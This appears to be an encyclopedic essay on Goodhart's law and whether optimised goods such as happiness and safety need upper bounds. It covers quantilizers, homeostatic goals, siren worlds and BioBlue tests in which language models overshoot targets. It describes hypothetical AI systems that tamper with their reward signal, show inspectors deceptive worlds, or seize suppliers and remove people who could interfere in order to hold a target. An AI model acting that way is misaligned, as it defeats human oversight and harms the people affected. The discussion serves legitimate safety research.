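# Why apparent improvements may still need upper bounds

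## How a good measure can stop tracking what people value

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number which tracks something people want often stops tracking it once someone tries to change the number. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. In familiar cases, the number is a crude stand-in, as exam marks are for learning. The law is harder to think about when the number looks like a good in itself, such as happiness or safety, because more of it then seems better almost by definition.

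Suppose a government, or a powerful AI system, sets out to raise the happiness that people report. It would start with ordinary improvements such as better health care, less poverty, and less loneliness. Much later, the easiest way to raise reported happiness further may be to act on the brain to produce the feeling without the life or events that normally cause it. This is called wireheading, a word AI researchers also use for a machine that takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the work the reward was meant to encourage.

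A measure of safety can fail in the same way. Guard rails, clean water and better brakes all reduce injuries and take little from anyone. Further reductions could come from bans on driving, climbing and meeting strangers, and eventually from locking people in padded rooms. Safety obtained by removing people's freedom to act, move or meet others is confinement. HotHardware's *Oxford Professor Says Future AI Could Enslave Humans* reports a scenario from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong that combines both examples, in which machines instructed to keep humans safe and happy might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Injuries would fall to almost nothing, and any reported mood would be excellent.

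A measure is a quantity, such as reported happiness or recorded injuries, that people observe and raise or lower in place of what they value. Much of the literature calls it a "proxy". It stands in for true value, which is how good an outcome is by everything people care about, whether or not anyone can measure it. A measure's tested range covers the levels at which people have observed its link to true value. Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely a process searches for outcomes that score well on the measure. It is low when a ministry chooses between three policies and high when a system can search millions of plans, including ones no official would think of.

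Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure to levels where its old link to true value no longer holds. The term comes from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who sorted Goodhart effects into four kinds. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sets them out more formally. The other three are regressional failures, which come from noise in the measure; causal failures, in which acting on the measure breaks its connection to the goal; and adversarial failures, in which other agents game the measure. In the extremal kind, the original link may have been real. But situations with extreme scores are so rare in ordinary experience that they barely affect any correlation computed from it, so the correlation can be strong even if some of those situations have very low true value.

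### Garrabrant's disc

Garrabrant illustrated this with a geometric example in which the measure, U, and the true value, V, follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution and tend to rise together. Removing every point outside a disc leaves only combinations with U² + V² < n. The edge of the disc determines which outcomes are possible, and it need not follow the correlation, which describes where outcomes usually fall.

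Let n be 100, which gives the disc a radius of 10, and suppose U and V each have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Someone who draws outcomes at random and keeps the one with the highest U will do well for a long time. The best of a million draws has a U of nearly 5 and, on average, a V of nearly 4. V rises by about 0.8 for each further unit of U, until the trend line meets the edge of the disc at roughly U = 7.8 and V = 6.2. Past that point, V has to fall as U rises. The highest V available is about 4.4 at U = 9 and about 1.4 at U = 9.9. As U approaches its limit of 10, V goes to 0.

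The million draws don't show this. Reaching U = 8 by chance would take more than a thousand trillion draws, so an analyst with an enormous data set would still report a steady, substantial correlation.

In this example, though, the most extreme selection ends no worse than a random draw. It loses everything that moderate selection had gained, but a V of 0 is still the average for the whole population. Wireheading and confinement are supposed to be worse than the ordinary life people started from, so the possible outcomes must form a shape other than a disc, one in which extreme selection pushes V below the average. Garrabrant also chose the disc by hand. It proves that a strong correlation can coexist with a collapse at the extreme, but it doesn't show how often real goods behave this way.

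The regressional kind needs a different response. Here the measure is the true value plus random error, so a high score tends to include some lucky error. If true value and error are independent, normally distributed around 0 and equally spread out, a score of 4 predicts a true value of 2, and a score of 6 predicts a true value of 3. The option that scored 6 is still a better bet than the one that scored 4, so the right policy is to choose the highest-scoring option but discount its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable because every inexact measure has it. It is no reason to cap the measure, at least when huge errors are rare. When huge errors are common and independent of true value, *When is Goodhart catastrophic* finds that very hard selection can end up gaining nothing, although it does not push true value below where it began.

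*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a basketball team drafted on height alone. Height is a fair but imperfect guide to ability, so the chosen players will fall somewhat short of what the trend predicts, which is called regressional Goodhart. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, illustrates a second failure, extremal Goodhart. He needed leg braces to walk, and no refinement of the trend among ordinary players would have predicted how he would play. Demski and Garrabrant compare the two failures to the difference between interpolation, which estimates between known points, and extrapolation, which estimates beyond them. Extremal Goodhart especially worries them because a measure can look sound under weak optimisation and then fail with little or no warning under strong optimisation.

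### Two ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant give two routes to extremal failure. In one, the true relationship is the same everywhere, but people use too simple a model of it. Suppose true value is x − x²/100, where x is the level of the measure, and nobody has ever seen x above 5. In that range the squared term never subtracts more than 0.25, so the straight line "value = x" fits almost perfectly, and most people would sensibly use it. At x = 50 the line predicts 50, but the actual value is 25, and at x = 100 the actual value is 0. The data did in principle contain the curve, but the bend was too slight to notice, and optimisation moved x into the region where it mattered most.

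In the other case, the relationship between the measure and the true value changes. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the true value equals the measure plus one term below a threshold *a*, and the measure plus a different term above it. For example, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so the relationship between recorded speed and damage changes at the top of its scale. The relationship between wind speed and height also changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Better statistics from below the threshold would not help, because the model was already correct there.

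Wireheading seems to come from a change in the conditions that made a measure track what people value, more than from overlooking a bend in the relationship between the two. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes a toy example. An AI system sees pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and of unsmiling people with the word "sad", and its reward depends on those labels. As long as word and face always agree, it makes no difference which of the two the reward is about. Then the system gains the ability to change the text, and unsmiling people appear with "happy" written over them. Survey answers and contented lives may likewise go together today partly because nobody can easily change the answers alone.

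Demski and Garrabrant are unsure how to classify wireheading. It could be extremal, since options with exceptionally high scores tend to be the ones that tamper with the score. It could equally be causal, since intervening breaks the link between the score and what people value. The classification matters in practice because an upper bound on reported happiness guards against failures that occur only at very high levels, but does little against tampering itself. A drug could hold people's answers at seven out of ten just as well as at ten.

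### Three curves for a good

Even when people measure a good perfectly, its true value can change in different ways as they get more of it. The value may keep rising. It may level off, so that more of the good adds ever less value but never does harm. Or it may reach a turning point, after which more of the good lowers true value. Sugar has such a turning point, and a taste for it served people well when it was scarce but serves them badly now that it is cheap. The figures below come from three simple formulas, chosen so that the curves start with the same slope.

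| Amount of the good (x) | Keeps rising: x | Levels off: 100x/(100 + x) | Has a turning point: x − x²/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.76 | 4.75 |
| 50 | 50 | 33.3 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 66.7 | −200 |

If the good follows the rising curve, an upper bound only loses value. If it follows the curve that levels off, people at 200 are still better off than people at 100, so a bound wouldn't protect them from any harm. There is just less reason to keep pushing, particularly when the same effort could do more elsewhere. Only the last curve justifies an upper bound in itself, because it peaks at x = 50 and every unit after that is a loss, even if it is free. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) draws a similar distinction for measures, between a weak form of the law, in which pushing too far is useless, and a strong form,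 in which it is harmful.

Even when the value of a good only levels off, total value can fall once we count what people give up to get it. Suppose that each unit of x on the levelling-off curve uses up a quarter of a unit of something else people value. The total then rises only until x = 100, and by x = 300 it is back to zero. The good itself never becomes harmful, but past x = 100 each extra unit uses up more value than it adds. Since true value includes everything people care about, the overall curve has a turning point. Safety is plausibly a good of this sort, because it is hard to see how being less likely to die could be bad in itself, but people could easily give up too much for it.

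In the top row of the table, at x = 5, the levelling-off curve and the curve with a turning point differ by 0.01, which no survey of human welfare could detect. Someone whose experience stops at 5 therefore cannot tell whether 200 would be pleasant or ruinous. This ignorance may justify a provisional bound, which keeps people near the tested range until there is evidence from beyond it and should loosen if that evidence turns out well. The bound also needs some positive reason to suspect a turning point, because otherwise every good would need a bound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the Goodhart mechanisms do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse.

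### Bounds, floors and what the measure leaves out

An upper bound is a level people must not push a measure above, even if more looks better, and a floor is a level they must not let it fall below. Floors under good things are uncontroversial, and most safety rules are floors. A two-sided range sets both a floor and an upper bound on the same measure. People readily accept such a range for room temperature, but it sounds perverse for happiness or safety because the upper bound forbids an apparent improvement.

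An upper bound on safety could prevent people from being confined for their own protection, but so could a minimum level of freedom of movement, with no limit on safety. The minimum would block only the safety gains that come from locking people in, so safety could keep rising through better medicine and stronger buildings. The upper bound would block both kinds of gain, but its advantage is that nobody has to know in advance that freedom is what's at risk.

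The computer scientist Stuart Russell described that last difficulty in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), in a form that underlies much of the present worry. He considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

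Optimizing a measure often pushes the variables it leaves out to extremes, but not always, because a variable with no bearing on the objective has no particular reason to move. The danger comes from variables that trade off against the objective, even slightly. Suppose each hour a person spends outdoors slightly raises their risk of injury. Anyone who enjoys being outdoors accepts that risk, but a system whose objective is to minimize the injury count has no reason to keep even one such hour. If it can search widely enough, it will cut the hours to zero. Time outdoors is an unmentioned feature, something people value that the measure leaves out. It goes to an extreme even though the injury count need not change much, since that count cannot fall below zero. The last small gains in safety may take away the most freedom.

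There are four main views on what to do about this. The first is to put upper bounds on improvements as well as on harms, so that optimisation stops before it reaches levels where nobody knows what the measure means. The second is to find a better measure, one that includes the freedom and the real events that confinement and wireheading destroy, and maximise it without a limit. The third is to reject any range set around present levels, because a world held close to today's happiness and safety would also keep today's misery and danger. The fourth is to set an upper bound but raise or lower it as evidence about higher levels comes in.

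## The case for upper bounds on improvements

People who want upper bounds on improvements don't have to claim that happiness or safety turns bad at some known level. Their basic argument is about ignorance, and it has four steps:

1. People have observed the link between the measure and true value only inside the tested range.
2. Strong optimisation takes the measure out of that range, because the highest available scores usually lie beyond anything people have tried.
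3. Beyond the range, the loss if the link fails can be far larger than the gain if it holds.
4. People should therefore set an upper bound near the edge of the tested range, even where more still looks better.

Even a little doubt about the link between a measure and true value can justify an upper bound. Suppose one more unit of the measure adds 1 to true value if the link holds and subtracts 50 if it fails. If the chance of failure is p, the extra unit is worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × 50 = 1 − 51p on average, which is zero when p is 1 in 51, or just under 2%. At a failure chance of 1%, the extra unit gains 0.49 on average. At 5%, it loses 1.55, so someone who is 95% confident that the link will hold still has good reason to stop.

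With a gain of g and a loss of L, the break-even chance of failure is g/(g + L). If an extra unit adds 1, it is worthwhile up to a failure chance of 1 in 6 when the loss is 5, but only up to about 1 in 1,000 when the loss is 1,000. The break-even chance also falls as a good levels off, because each further unit adds less while the possible loss stays the same. The figures below use the earlier levelling-off curve, 100x/(100 + x), and a loss of 50.

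| Level already reached (x) | Gain from one more unit if the link holds | Failure chance above which the unit is a bad bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 | about 2% |
| 100 | about 0.25 | about 0.5% |
| 900 | about 0.01 | about 0.02% |

Even when the benefit of a good only levels off, people should stop at some point if each further unit carries a small, constant risk of a large loss.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that losses beyond the tested range exceed gains. If success there gained 50 and failure lost 50, the break-even chance of failure would be one half. One defence is that a good life depends on many things. Losing freedom or friendship can ruin an otherwise excellent life, whereas doubling one good thing seldom doubles the value of the whole. Some losses are also permanent. This defence is less convincing where present conditions are terrible, since stopping there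 leaves people in those conditions. The figures of 1 and 50 are also only illustrations, and the chance of failure is hard to estimate because nobody has been beyond the tested range, which is also why people want the bound.

The argument also matters less when optimisation is weak. A health ministry that copies a neighbouring country's vaccination programme stays within the tested range, so an upper bound would add nothing.

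### Goals with a target instead of a maximum

Homeostasis is the process by which living things keep temperature, hunger and other conditions within a tolerable range. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that too much of something harms the very objective an agent was pursuing, apart from any side effects, and that this seems to hold for most or even all biological objectives. For example, an animal that drinks far too much water upsets the fluid balance it was drinking to restore.

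He proposes giving AI systems goals of the same kind. Each goal has a target, and the system loses points for being above it as well as below it. The simplest version of the score is

U = −[w₁(x₁ − t₁)² + w₂(x₂ − t₂)² + …]

where x is the current level of each goal, t is its target and w is its weight. Suppose food and water each have a target of 10 and a weight of 1. An agent with 20 units of food and no water scores −200, and one with 8 units of each scores −8. An agent that simply added up its supplies would prefer the first situation, with a total of 20 against 16, and would die of thirst.

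Pihlakas lists happiness and novelty among the goals that should have a comfortable range, and suggests more tentatively that safety, fairness and efficiency may need one too. He accepts that a badly chosen target could also do damage. If the target for happiness were too low, the system would push people down to it, which an upper bound on the system's efforts would not require.

*Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) uses the penalty f(x) = −(cx)², where x is the distance from the target and c is a scaling factor. This formula fits safety less easily than happiness. One target mentioned in the paper is zero harm. Harm cannot fall below zero, so nobody can overshoot that target, and a world of total confinement with no injuries would score perfectly on it.

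The squared penalty at least weakens the agent's incentive to confine people. With c = 1, cutting injuries from 10 to 9 improves the score by 19, but cutting them from 1 to 0 improves it by only 1. If preventing the last injury meant moving people's freedom 2 units away from its target, the agent would lose 4 to gain 1, so it would not prevent that injury. This protection exists only if somebody has included freedom among the agent's goals.

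Pihlakas wants to limit the effort spent on checking for safety. An AI system with an unlimited duty to verify that it has caused no harm might use the resources of the entire universe to do so, so he would give the checks diminishing returns. This limit is easier to accept than a limit on safety itself, because it restricts the resources the system may use without preventing people from becoming safer.

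A penalty also differs from an upper bound. Smith and colleagues combine the squared penalty with linear performance goals, f(x) = cx, which have no limit. With c = 1 throughout, a performance gain of 25 exactly offsets being 5 units off target, and a gain of 10,000 offsets being 100 units off. A sufficiently productive agent could therefore stray almost any distance from the target without a net loss. A strict upper bound would forbid this trade however large the gain.

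The formula that Smith and colleagues single out from their experiments does not penalise overshoot. It scores gains as ln(cx + 1), which levels off, and losses as 1 − exp(−cx), which grows steeper as losses increase. An agent using it learned faster than with the previous best method on a simulated task of delivering bottles without leaving broken ones behind. This supports using rewards that level off, which is a weaker requirement than using rewards that fall past some point.

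Smith and colleagues also suggest that having several goals, none of which can dominate, protects against Goodhart's law because it avoids putting too much pressure on any single measure. For this to work, the measures would have to be somewhat uncorrelated. One drug might raise reported happiness, trust and sense of meaning, for example, so these may not work as three separate measures.

The "hormetic" proposal of 2025 reaches a similar curve from toxicology, where hormesis means that a substance helps at low doses and harms at high ones. It models the benefit of an action the same way. The simplest formula of this shape is the earlier curve with a turning point, x − x²/100, which equals 25 − (x − 50)²/100. Apart from the constant 25, this is a homeostatic goal with a target of 50 and a weight of 1/100. In practice, Pihlakas's designer chooses the target, while setting it in a hormetic model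 requires evidence of how benefit changes with dose. Researchers can get that evidence for a drug from trials at higher doses, but nobody has data on the happiness of a whole society beyond its peak, if there is one.

### Siren worlds and the best bet

Armstrong argues for restraint for a different reason, the danger of searching too widely. In his thought experiment, a malicious superintelligent AI is confined to designing possible future worlds. People inspect the designs, and any world they approve becomes real. The AI has to be honest about how to bring each world about, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds to show. It would therefore look for what Armstrong calls a siren world, one that seems irresistible on inspection but hides terrible suffering where the inspectors won't find it. Such worlds can exist because any inspection is much simpler than an entire future.

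The same problem can arise without the AI. If siren worlds are possible, an unrestricted search through all possible worlds will eventually find them, whoever runs it. The search will also find what Armstrong calls marketing worlds, which contain no deliberate evil but score highly because everything in them serves to impress the inspectors. People in a marketing world might spend every waking hour proclaiming how happy they are, while people in a good world would mostly get on with their lives.

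Armstrong's remedies all involve searching less hard. People could decide what counts as an acceptable world and choose at random among the worlds that pass. Siren and marketing worlds have to meet very specific conditions, so he expects ordinary acceptable worlds to far outnumber them. People could also look at fewer worlds, but a thousand random ones would probably include nothing good, and he guesses that finding good ones would take at least a trillion. Or they could limit the choice to 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which allow 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) futures. A marketing world is unlikely among so few, provided that none of the decisions switches on an AI that is trying to impress the inspectors.

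Choosing at random among worlds that score above a pass mark sets a lower bound on the score, not an upper bound. The highest-scoring worlds remain eligible, though each has only a tiny chance of selection.

One reader objected that Armstrong had given no reason to expect better results from a lower pass mark. The world with the highest inspection score may well not be the one with the highest true value, but nothing shows that its true value is especially low. Lowering the pass mark lets in both better and worse worlds, and if the score is the best available estimate of true value, the top-scoring world should still be the best bet. Another reader was horrified by the idea of repairing a faulty goal by pursuing it less effectively.

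Armstrong agreed that the highest-scoring world could differ from the one people most want without being terrible. But he said it would probably be bad, because maximizing the score diverts effort from everything else. If people want apples and the score counts bananas, the world with the most bananas is likely to contain no apples.

A small example shows when this reply works. Suppose 100 plots can each grow either apples or bananas. People want both, so the true value is apples × bananas ÷ 100, but the score counts only bananas. With x plots of bananas, the true value is x − x²/100. The table gives the average result of choosing at random among all worlds that reach the pass mark.

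| Pass mark (bananas) | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 |
| 25 | 18.75 |
| 50 | 16.7 |
| 90 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 0 |

A modest pass mark helps a little, but a demanding one leads to a very bad outcome. An agent that maximised bananas up to a bound of 50 would do better than any of these, with a true value of 25. However, its designers would have to know where to set the bound, because a bound of 90 would give a true value of only 9.

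Now suppose that the bananas grow on swampland where apples cannot grow, and that there are always 50 plots of apples elsewhere. True value is then half the number of bananas. The reader is right in this case, because the top-scoring world is also the best, with a value of 50, while a random choice among worlds that score above a pass mark of 50 averages only 37.5.

So the dispute depends on whether raising the score uses up things people value. At ordinary levels it often doesn't, because idle land or wasted effort can be used instead. Near the maximum, that slack is gone, and a very strong search will have found every way to raise the score slightly by sacrificing something else. This supports Armstrong's reply for marketing worlds, but supports it less for siren worlds. Hiding vast suffering also takes effort, as he acknowledges, and a world where the same effort went into making things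 good might score just as well.

A limited search may not stay safe as AI systems improve. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, considers a safety method unsatisfactory in the long term if it critically depends on a system's failure to think of some strategy. Armstrong's 33 million futures are reassuring as long as nobody can steer the choice among them, but a system that could shape the options before people chose would remove that reassurance.

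### Whether a range restrains a capable optimiser

An upper bound seems to leave an AI system with nothing to gain from drastic action. In Pihlakas's example, a system tasked with making 100 paperclips would make roughly that many and then stop, though Armstrong has shown that a target doesn't guarantee this in an uncertain world.

He considers an agent that runs a factory and has a target of 15 widgets. Its score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets produced. Breakdowns and late deliveries make v vary around some average, m. To find the expected score, write v − 15 as (v − m) + (m − 15) and square the sum. The cross term, 2(v − m)(m − 15), averages out to zero because v is above m as much as it is below. What remains is

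E[−(v − 15)²] = −variance of v − (m − 15)²

The agent can remove the last term by doing its job and producing 15 widgets on average. It can then improve its score only by reducing the variance. The expected loss is 9 if the standard deviation of v is 3, and 0.01 if it is 0.1. Reducing the standard deviation from 3 to 0.1 therefore improves the agent's score about as much as correcting an average that is off by three widgets.

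An agent running a factory might keep output on target by adding spare machines and holding bigger stocks. A more capable agent might take over its suppliers, then remove anyone who could interfere. The number of widgets stays ordinary, but its variance falls to a level nobody has ever seen, so extremal Goodhart recurs because the variance has no bound. The same would apply to a target for happiness. An agent that loses points whenever someone's mood moves away from 7 out of 10 gains by preventing both grief and falling in love.

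A flat range reduces this problem. Suppose the agent loses nothing while v stays between 12 and 18, and loses 1 whenever v falls outside that range. If v is normally distributed around 15, it falls outside the range 32% of the time with a standard deviation of 3, and 0.3% of the time with a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of v | Expected loss with a target of 15 | Expected loss with a range of 12 to 18 |
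|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | about 0.000000002 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | practically 0 |

Reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 still recovers 11% of the original loss with the single target, but less than 1% with the flat range. Widening the target therefore weakens the incentive to control the world, but the chance of a miss never reaches zero, and an agent with no other goals and free resources would keep reducing it. It might also doubt its own count and build more and more sensors to confirm it.

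A small penalty for effort would help a great deal here. If each further control measure reduced the agent's score by 0.01, an agent with the flat range would have no reason to act once the standard deviation had fallen to 1, because it could gain only another 0.003. With the single target, it could still gain almost 1. But the penalty has to reflect the harm the measure does to everyone, and a designer who could quantify all of that harm would have solved much of the original problem.

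A range also doesn't restrict how the agent reaches it. An ordinary level of a measure can come from a very unusual world, as with the drug that holds everyone's answers at seven out of ten. Taylor and colleagues use the term mild optimisation for systems that pursue their goals "without trying too hard" and stop when they have done pretty well. In their example, a team asks an AI system for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. The team would approve of renting computers for a broad search, but not of building robotic laboratories on a scale that damages the biosphere. Both plans could yield the same cure, so an upper bound on health wouldn't distinguish between them.

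### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a way to limit how strongly a system optimizes. Her abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes a system built to make money on the stock market without regard to whether it accidentally causes a crash. If the system searches for the most profitable plan, it might find one that causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts with plans that people might plausibly have chosen, ranks them by expected profit, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

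Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely human plans and q is 1%. The quantilizer picks at random from the best 100, so each of these has a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen instead of 1 in 10,000. Each becomes 100 times as likely, and in general no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely. The expected harm from a quantilizer's choice is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from a random human plan. This holds for any non-negative measure of harm, including harms the designers forgot to mention.

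For example, suppose that one of the 10,000 plans is a disaster with a cost of 1,000, that it ranks first for profit, and that the others cost nothing. A random human plan then has an expected cost of 0.1. Suppose also that profits, measured in standard deviations above the average human plan, follow a normal distribution.

| Share of plans kept (q) | Average profit score | Chance of the disaster | Expected cost |
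|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10% | 100 |
| Only the best plan | about 3.9 | 100% | 1,000 |

Going from the top-scoring tenth of plans to the single top-scoring plan slightly more than doubles the profit score but multiplies the expected cost by 1,000. This is the strongest reply to the claim that the top-scoring option is always the best bet. People can greatly reduce risk by giving up a moderate amount of score, without knowing which plan would be disastrous or in what way.

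The guarantee depends on how safe the human plans are. If people would cause a disaster one time in 100, a quantilizer with q = 1% might cause one every time. The guarantee also covers only a single choice. A system that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one. Setting q to 100% copies people, which keeps the risk at the human level but gives up the improvement, so the method is least useful for problems people can't already solve.

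One critic compared a quantilizer to a perfect optimiser limited to strategies that fit in log₂(1/q) bits, and dismissed the idea because safety researchers had already found such restrictions unsatisfying. The limit is less than 7 bits when q is 1% and about 20 bits when q is one in a million. The comparison is a useful warning against very small values of q, but it doesn't weaken the cost guarantee when q is moderate and the human plans are safe.

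A quantilizer limits optimisation pressure but sets no upper bound on the measure. If a plan from the human collection would make people far healthier than they have ever been, the quantilizer may choose it. This avoids a drawback of fixed ranges, which would rule out the same plan because of its result. It also means that a quantilizer does not protect against ordinary-looking plans that lead to extreme outcomes.

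### Whether language models hold a target

All of these proposals assume that an AI system will follow the goal its designers write down. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can hold a target. It ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times each, for 100 steps per run. At every step the model received the current state, the history and its latest reward, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

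The models faced four kinds of task. In one, the model harvested potatoes that grew back faster when it left more of them in the ground. In another, it decided how much to eat to keep a single bodily level near a target despite random changes. A harder version had two independent levels, each with a target of 100. In the fourth, the model divided up to ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. Small deviations from a homeostatic target carried no penalty, so the models could aim for a range instead of an exact value. The rewards contained no loophole, because the behaviour that earned the most was also the behaviour Pihlakas and Kuriakose wanted.

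Both models mostly succeeded with a single target. With two targets, both models sometimes behaved sensibly for a while and then drove one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to target for about 40 steps, then began to overeat, raising one of them. By step 91 that level was 210 above its target of 100, and the model ate another 10 units. In a worse run, the model ate 15 units at step 31, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions increased the amount to 325 units at step 99, when the level was nearly 11,000 above target.

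Pihlakas and Kuriakose show that these models can fall into runaway behavior, but they give no failure rates. They read the logs by hand to find recurring patterns, and published selected extracts with the raw data. Some runs went well throughout. The extracts that show runaway eating with two targets all come from GPT-4o mini. The Claude 3.5 Haiku extract shows a milder fault, in which the model replied only with 0 and 7 and let a level drift to 15 above target.

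Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models which flip into this behaviour usually don't recover. This is partly due to the design of the task, which let the models eat but gave them no way to lower a level. After a large overshoot, the only way to recover was to stop eating and wait for random changes to bring the level down, but the models failed to stop.

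Pihlakas and Kuriakose interpret the pattern as a possible slide into unlimited maximisation, and they suspect that training which simply adds rewards together encourages it. They also offer a more mundane explanation, that the model copies the pattern of its own recent answers. The worst run fits that explanation well, since a model could easily continue the sequence 15, 20, 25, 30 without pursuing any goal. Another version of *BioBlue* favours the copying hypothesis in its abstract, but leaves open why the problem appears only with several objectives. The instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" may also have contributed.

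The task with two goals that had diminishing returns produced a related failure. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave all ten units to the same goal at every step and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Adding a sentence about the benefit of balance to the instructions helped considerably, but one GPT-4o mini run with this hint still ended at 125 and 1,105.

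These are small models from 2024, several generations old by late 2026, and the experiments began at a hackathon with no outside funding, so the results are poor evidence of how often the strongest current systems would fail. A separate benchmark, *SimulCost* (2026), found something similar in a more practical task, in which language models choose settings for physics simulations and every attempt adds to the cost. Experts who read the logs found models that reached a good enough result early but kept looking for the best one, although the instructions explained that every attempt took money or time. They also found models that stopped as soon as a simulation gave a stable answer and missed cheaper solutions. This looks more like poor judgement about what is enough than a general drive towards more.

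More encouragingly for upper bounds, the models in BioBlue had little trouble following a simple limit on a single action, even though they lost track of a target over dozens of steps. When they divided resources between two goals, the instructions limited them to ten units per step, and the software rejected any answer that broke the rule. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that invalid answers were rare, if they occurred at all. A limit on a single action is also the easiest kind for outside software to enforce.

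## The case for a better measure instead of a bound

Upper bounds and quantilizers keep a faulty measure and limit how far, or how hard, a system pushes it. An alternative is to replace the measure. On this view, a system with the right measure could pursue it without limit, and wireheading and confinement show that somebody picked the wrong thing to maximise, not that people can have too much happiness or safety.

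### Report, feeling and welfare

"Happiness" can mean the report a person gives, such as 7 out of 10 on a survey, the feeling behind that report, or welfare, which is how well the person's life goes for them. In ordinary life, the three usually rise and fall together because events affect feelings and feelings affect answers.

Altering the answer breaks the link between report and feeling. An official could edit the survey results, or a drug could make people say "ten" whatever their mood, and nobody would feel any better. Producing bliss directly in the brain breaks the link between the feeling and the events that normally cause it, though a person who feels that bliss and answers "ten" is still telling the truth. Their life could be going less well than it feels only if something besides feelings matters to welfare.

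| What happens | Report | Feeling | Welfare, if only feelings matter | Welfare, if other things matter too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend recovers from an illness | rises | rises | rises | rises |
| An official edits the answers | rises | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| A device produces real but causeless bliss | rises | rises | rises | may fall, if bliss replaces the rest of life |

"Wireheading" covers both altered answers and causeless bliss, but they need different fixes. A perfect brain scanner would detect the altered answers, but it would correctly give causeless bliss the highest possible score, because it measures feelings. Confinement is like the bliss case. People locked in padded rooms really are hard to injure, so more accurate injury statistics would only confirm that the policy worked.

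### True Names

Replacing one measure with another doesn't help if the new one fails too. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth tells the story of a Soviet factory that was rewarded for the number of nails it made, so it made tiny, useless ones. When planners rewarded total weight instead, the factory made nails like lumps of steel. Wentworth wants what he calls a True Name, a mathematical formulation that keeps working even when someone optimises for it very hard.

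His example comes from security. Engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio, so they make sure the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An eavesdropper can still extract information with more complicated statistics. Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is its square. The correlation is zero, yet anyone who picks up a 0 knows the secret is 0.

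Wentworth's engineers should aim for zero mutual information instead. Its formula is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where X is the secret, Y is the leak, and the sum covers every combination of their values. In the example, the leak gives away 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to specify the secret. Mutual information is zero only when the leak is independent of the secret, and then no analysis of the leak alone can recover anything. Wentworth concludes that people are wrong to assume that every measure must eventually fail.

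A True Name doesn't have to be exact. Suppose a measure M is always within ε of true value V. Let a be the option with the highest M and b the option with the highest V. Then

V(a) ≥ M(a) − ε ≥ M(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

so someone who maximises the measure loses at most 2ε. If the error never exceeds 1 point, the loss never exceeds 2 points, even under unlimited optimisation pressure. But the condition has to hold for every option, including those far outside the tested range, where extremal Goodhart occurs.

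The security guarantee also covers only the signals someone thought to include. Suppose the secret is one random bit, and the leak reveals that bit but flips it whenever a second random bit is 1. The device's electricity use reveals the second bit. Neither signal alone has any mutual information with the secret, but an eavesdropper who records both can work it out exactly. A formula for welfare could have the same weakness if it is right about everything it includes but leaves something out.

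Wentworth thinks the real test of a True Name is to prove, with both mathematics and experiments, that whatever satisfies the formula also has the other properties people expect of the concept. He doesn't claim to have a True Name for human values, and he doesn't commit to whether one exists. He would also accept a "pointer", a process that could generate the right formula. Competition and reputation worked somewhat like a pointer for nails, leading manufacturers to make good ones long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. But he thinks it would be dangerous to rely on such luck with AI, because people have often got markets and encryption disastrously wrong, and a badly trained system's results may look fine at first.

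Charlie Steiner, who also writes on AI alignment, doubts that humans have a single set of true values. In *Goodhart*, he argues that people are physical systems whose behaviour fits several accounts of what they want. These accounts largely agree about familiar situations but disagree about strange ones. In the strangest situations, he thinks, the idea of a human preference stops making sense, so a better measure would not find a hidden paradise there. If he is right, even a very good account of human values would give us reason not to go far beyond the tested range.

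### Pleasure without an upper limit

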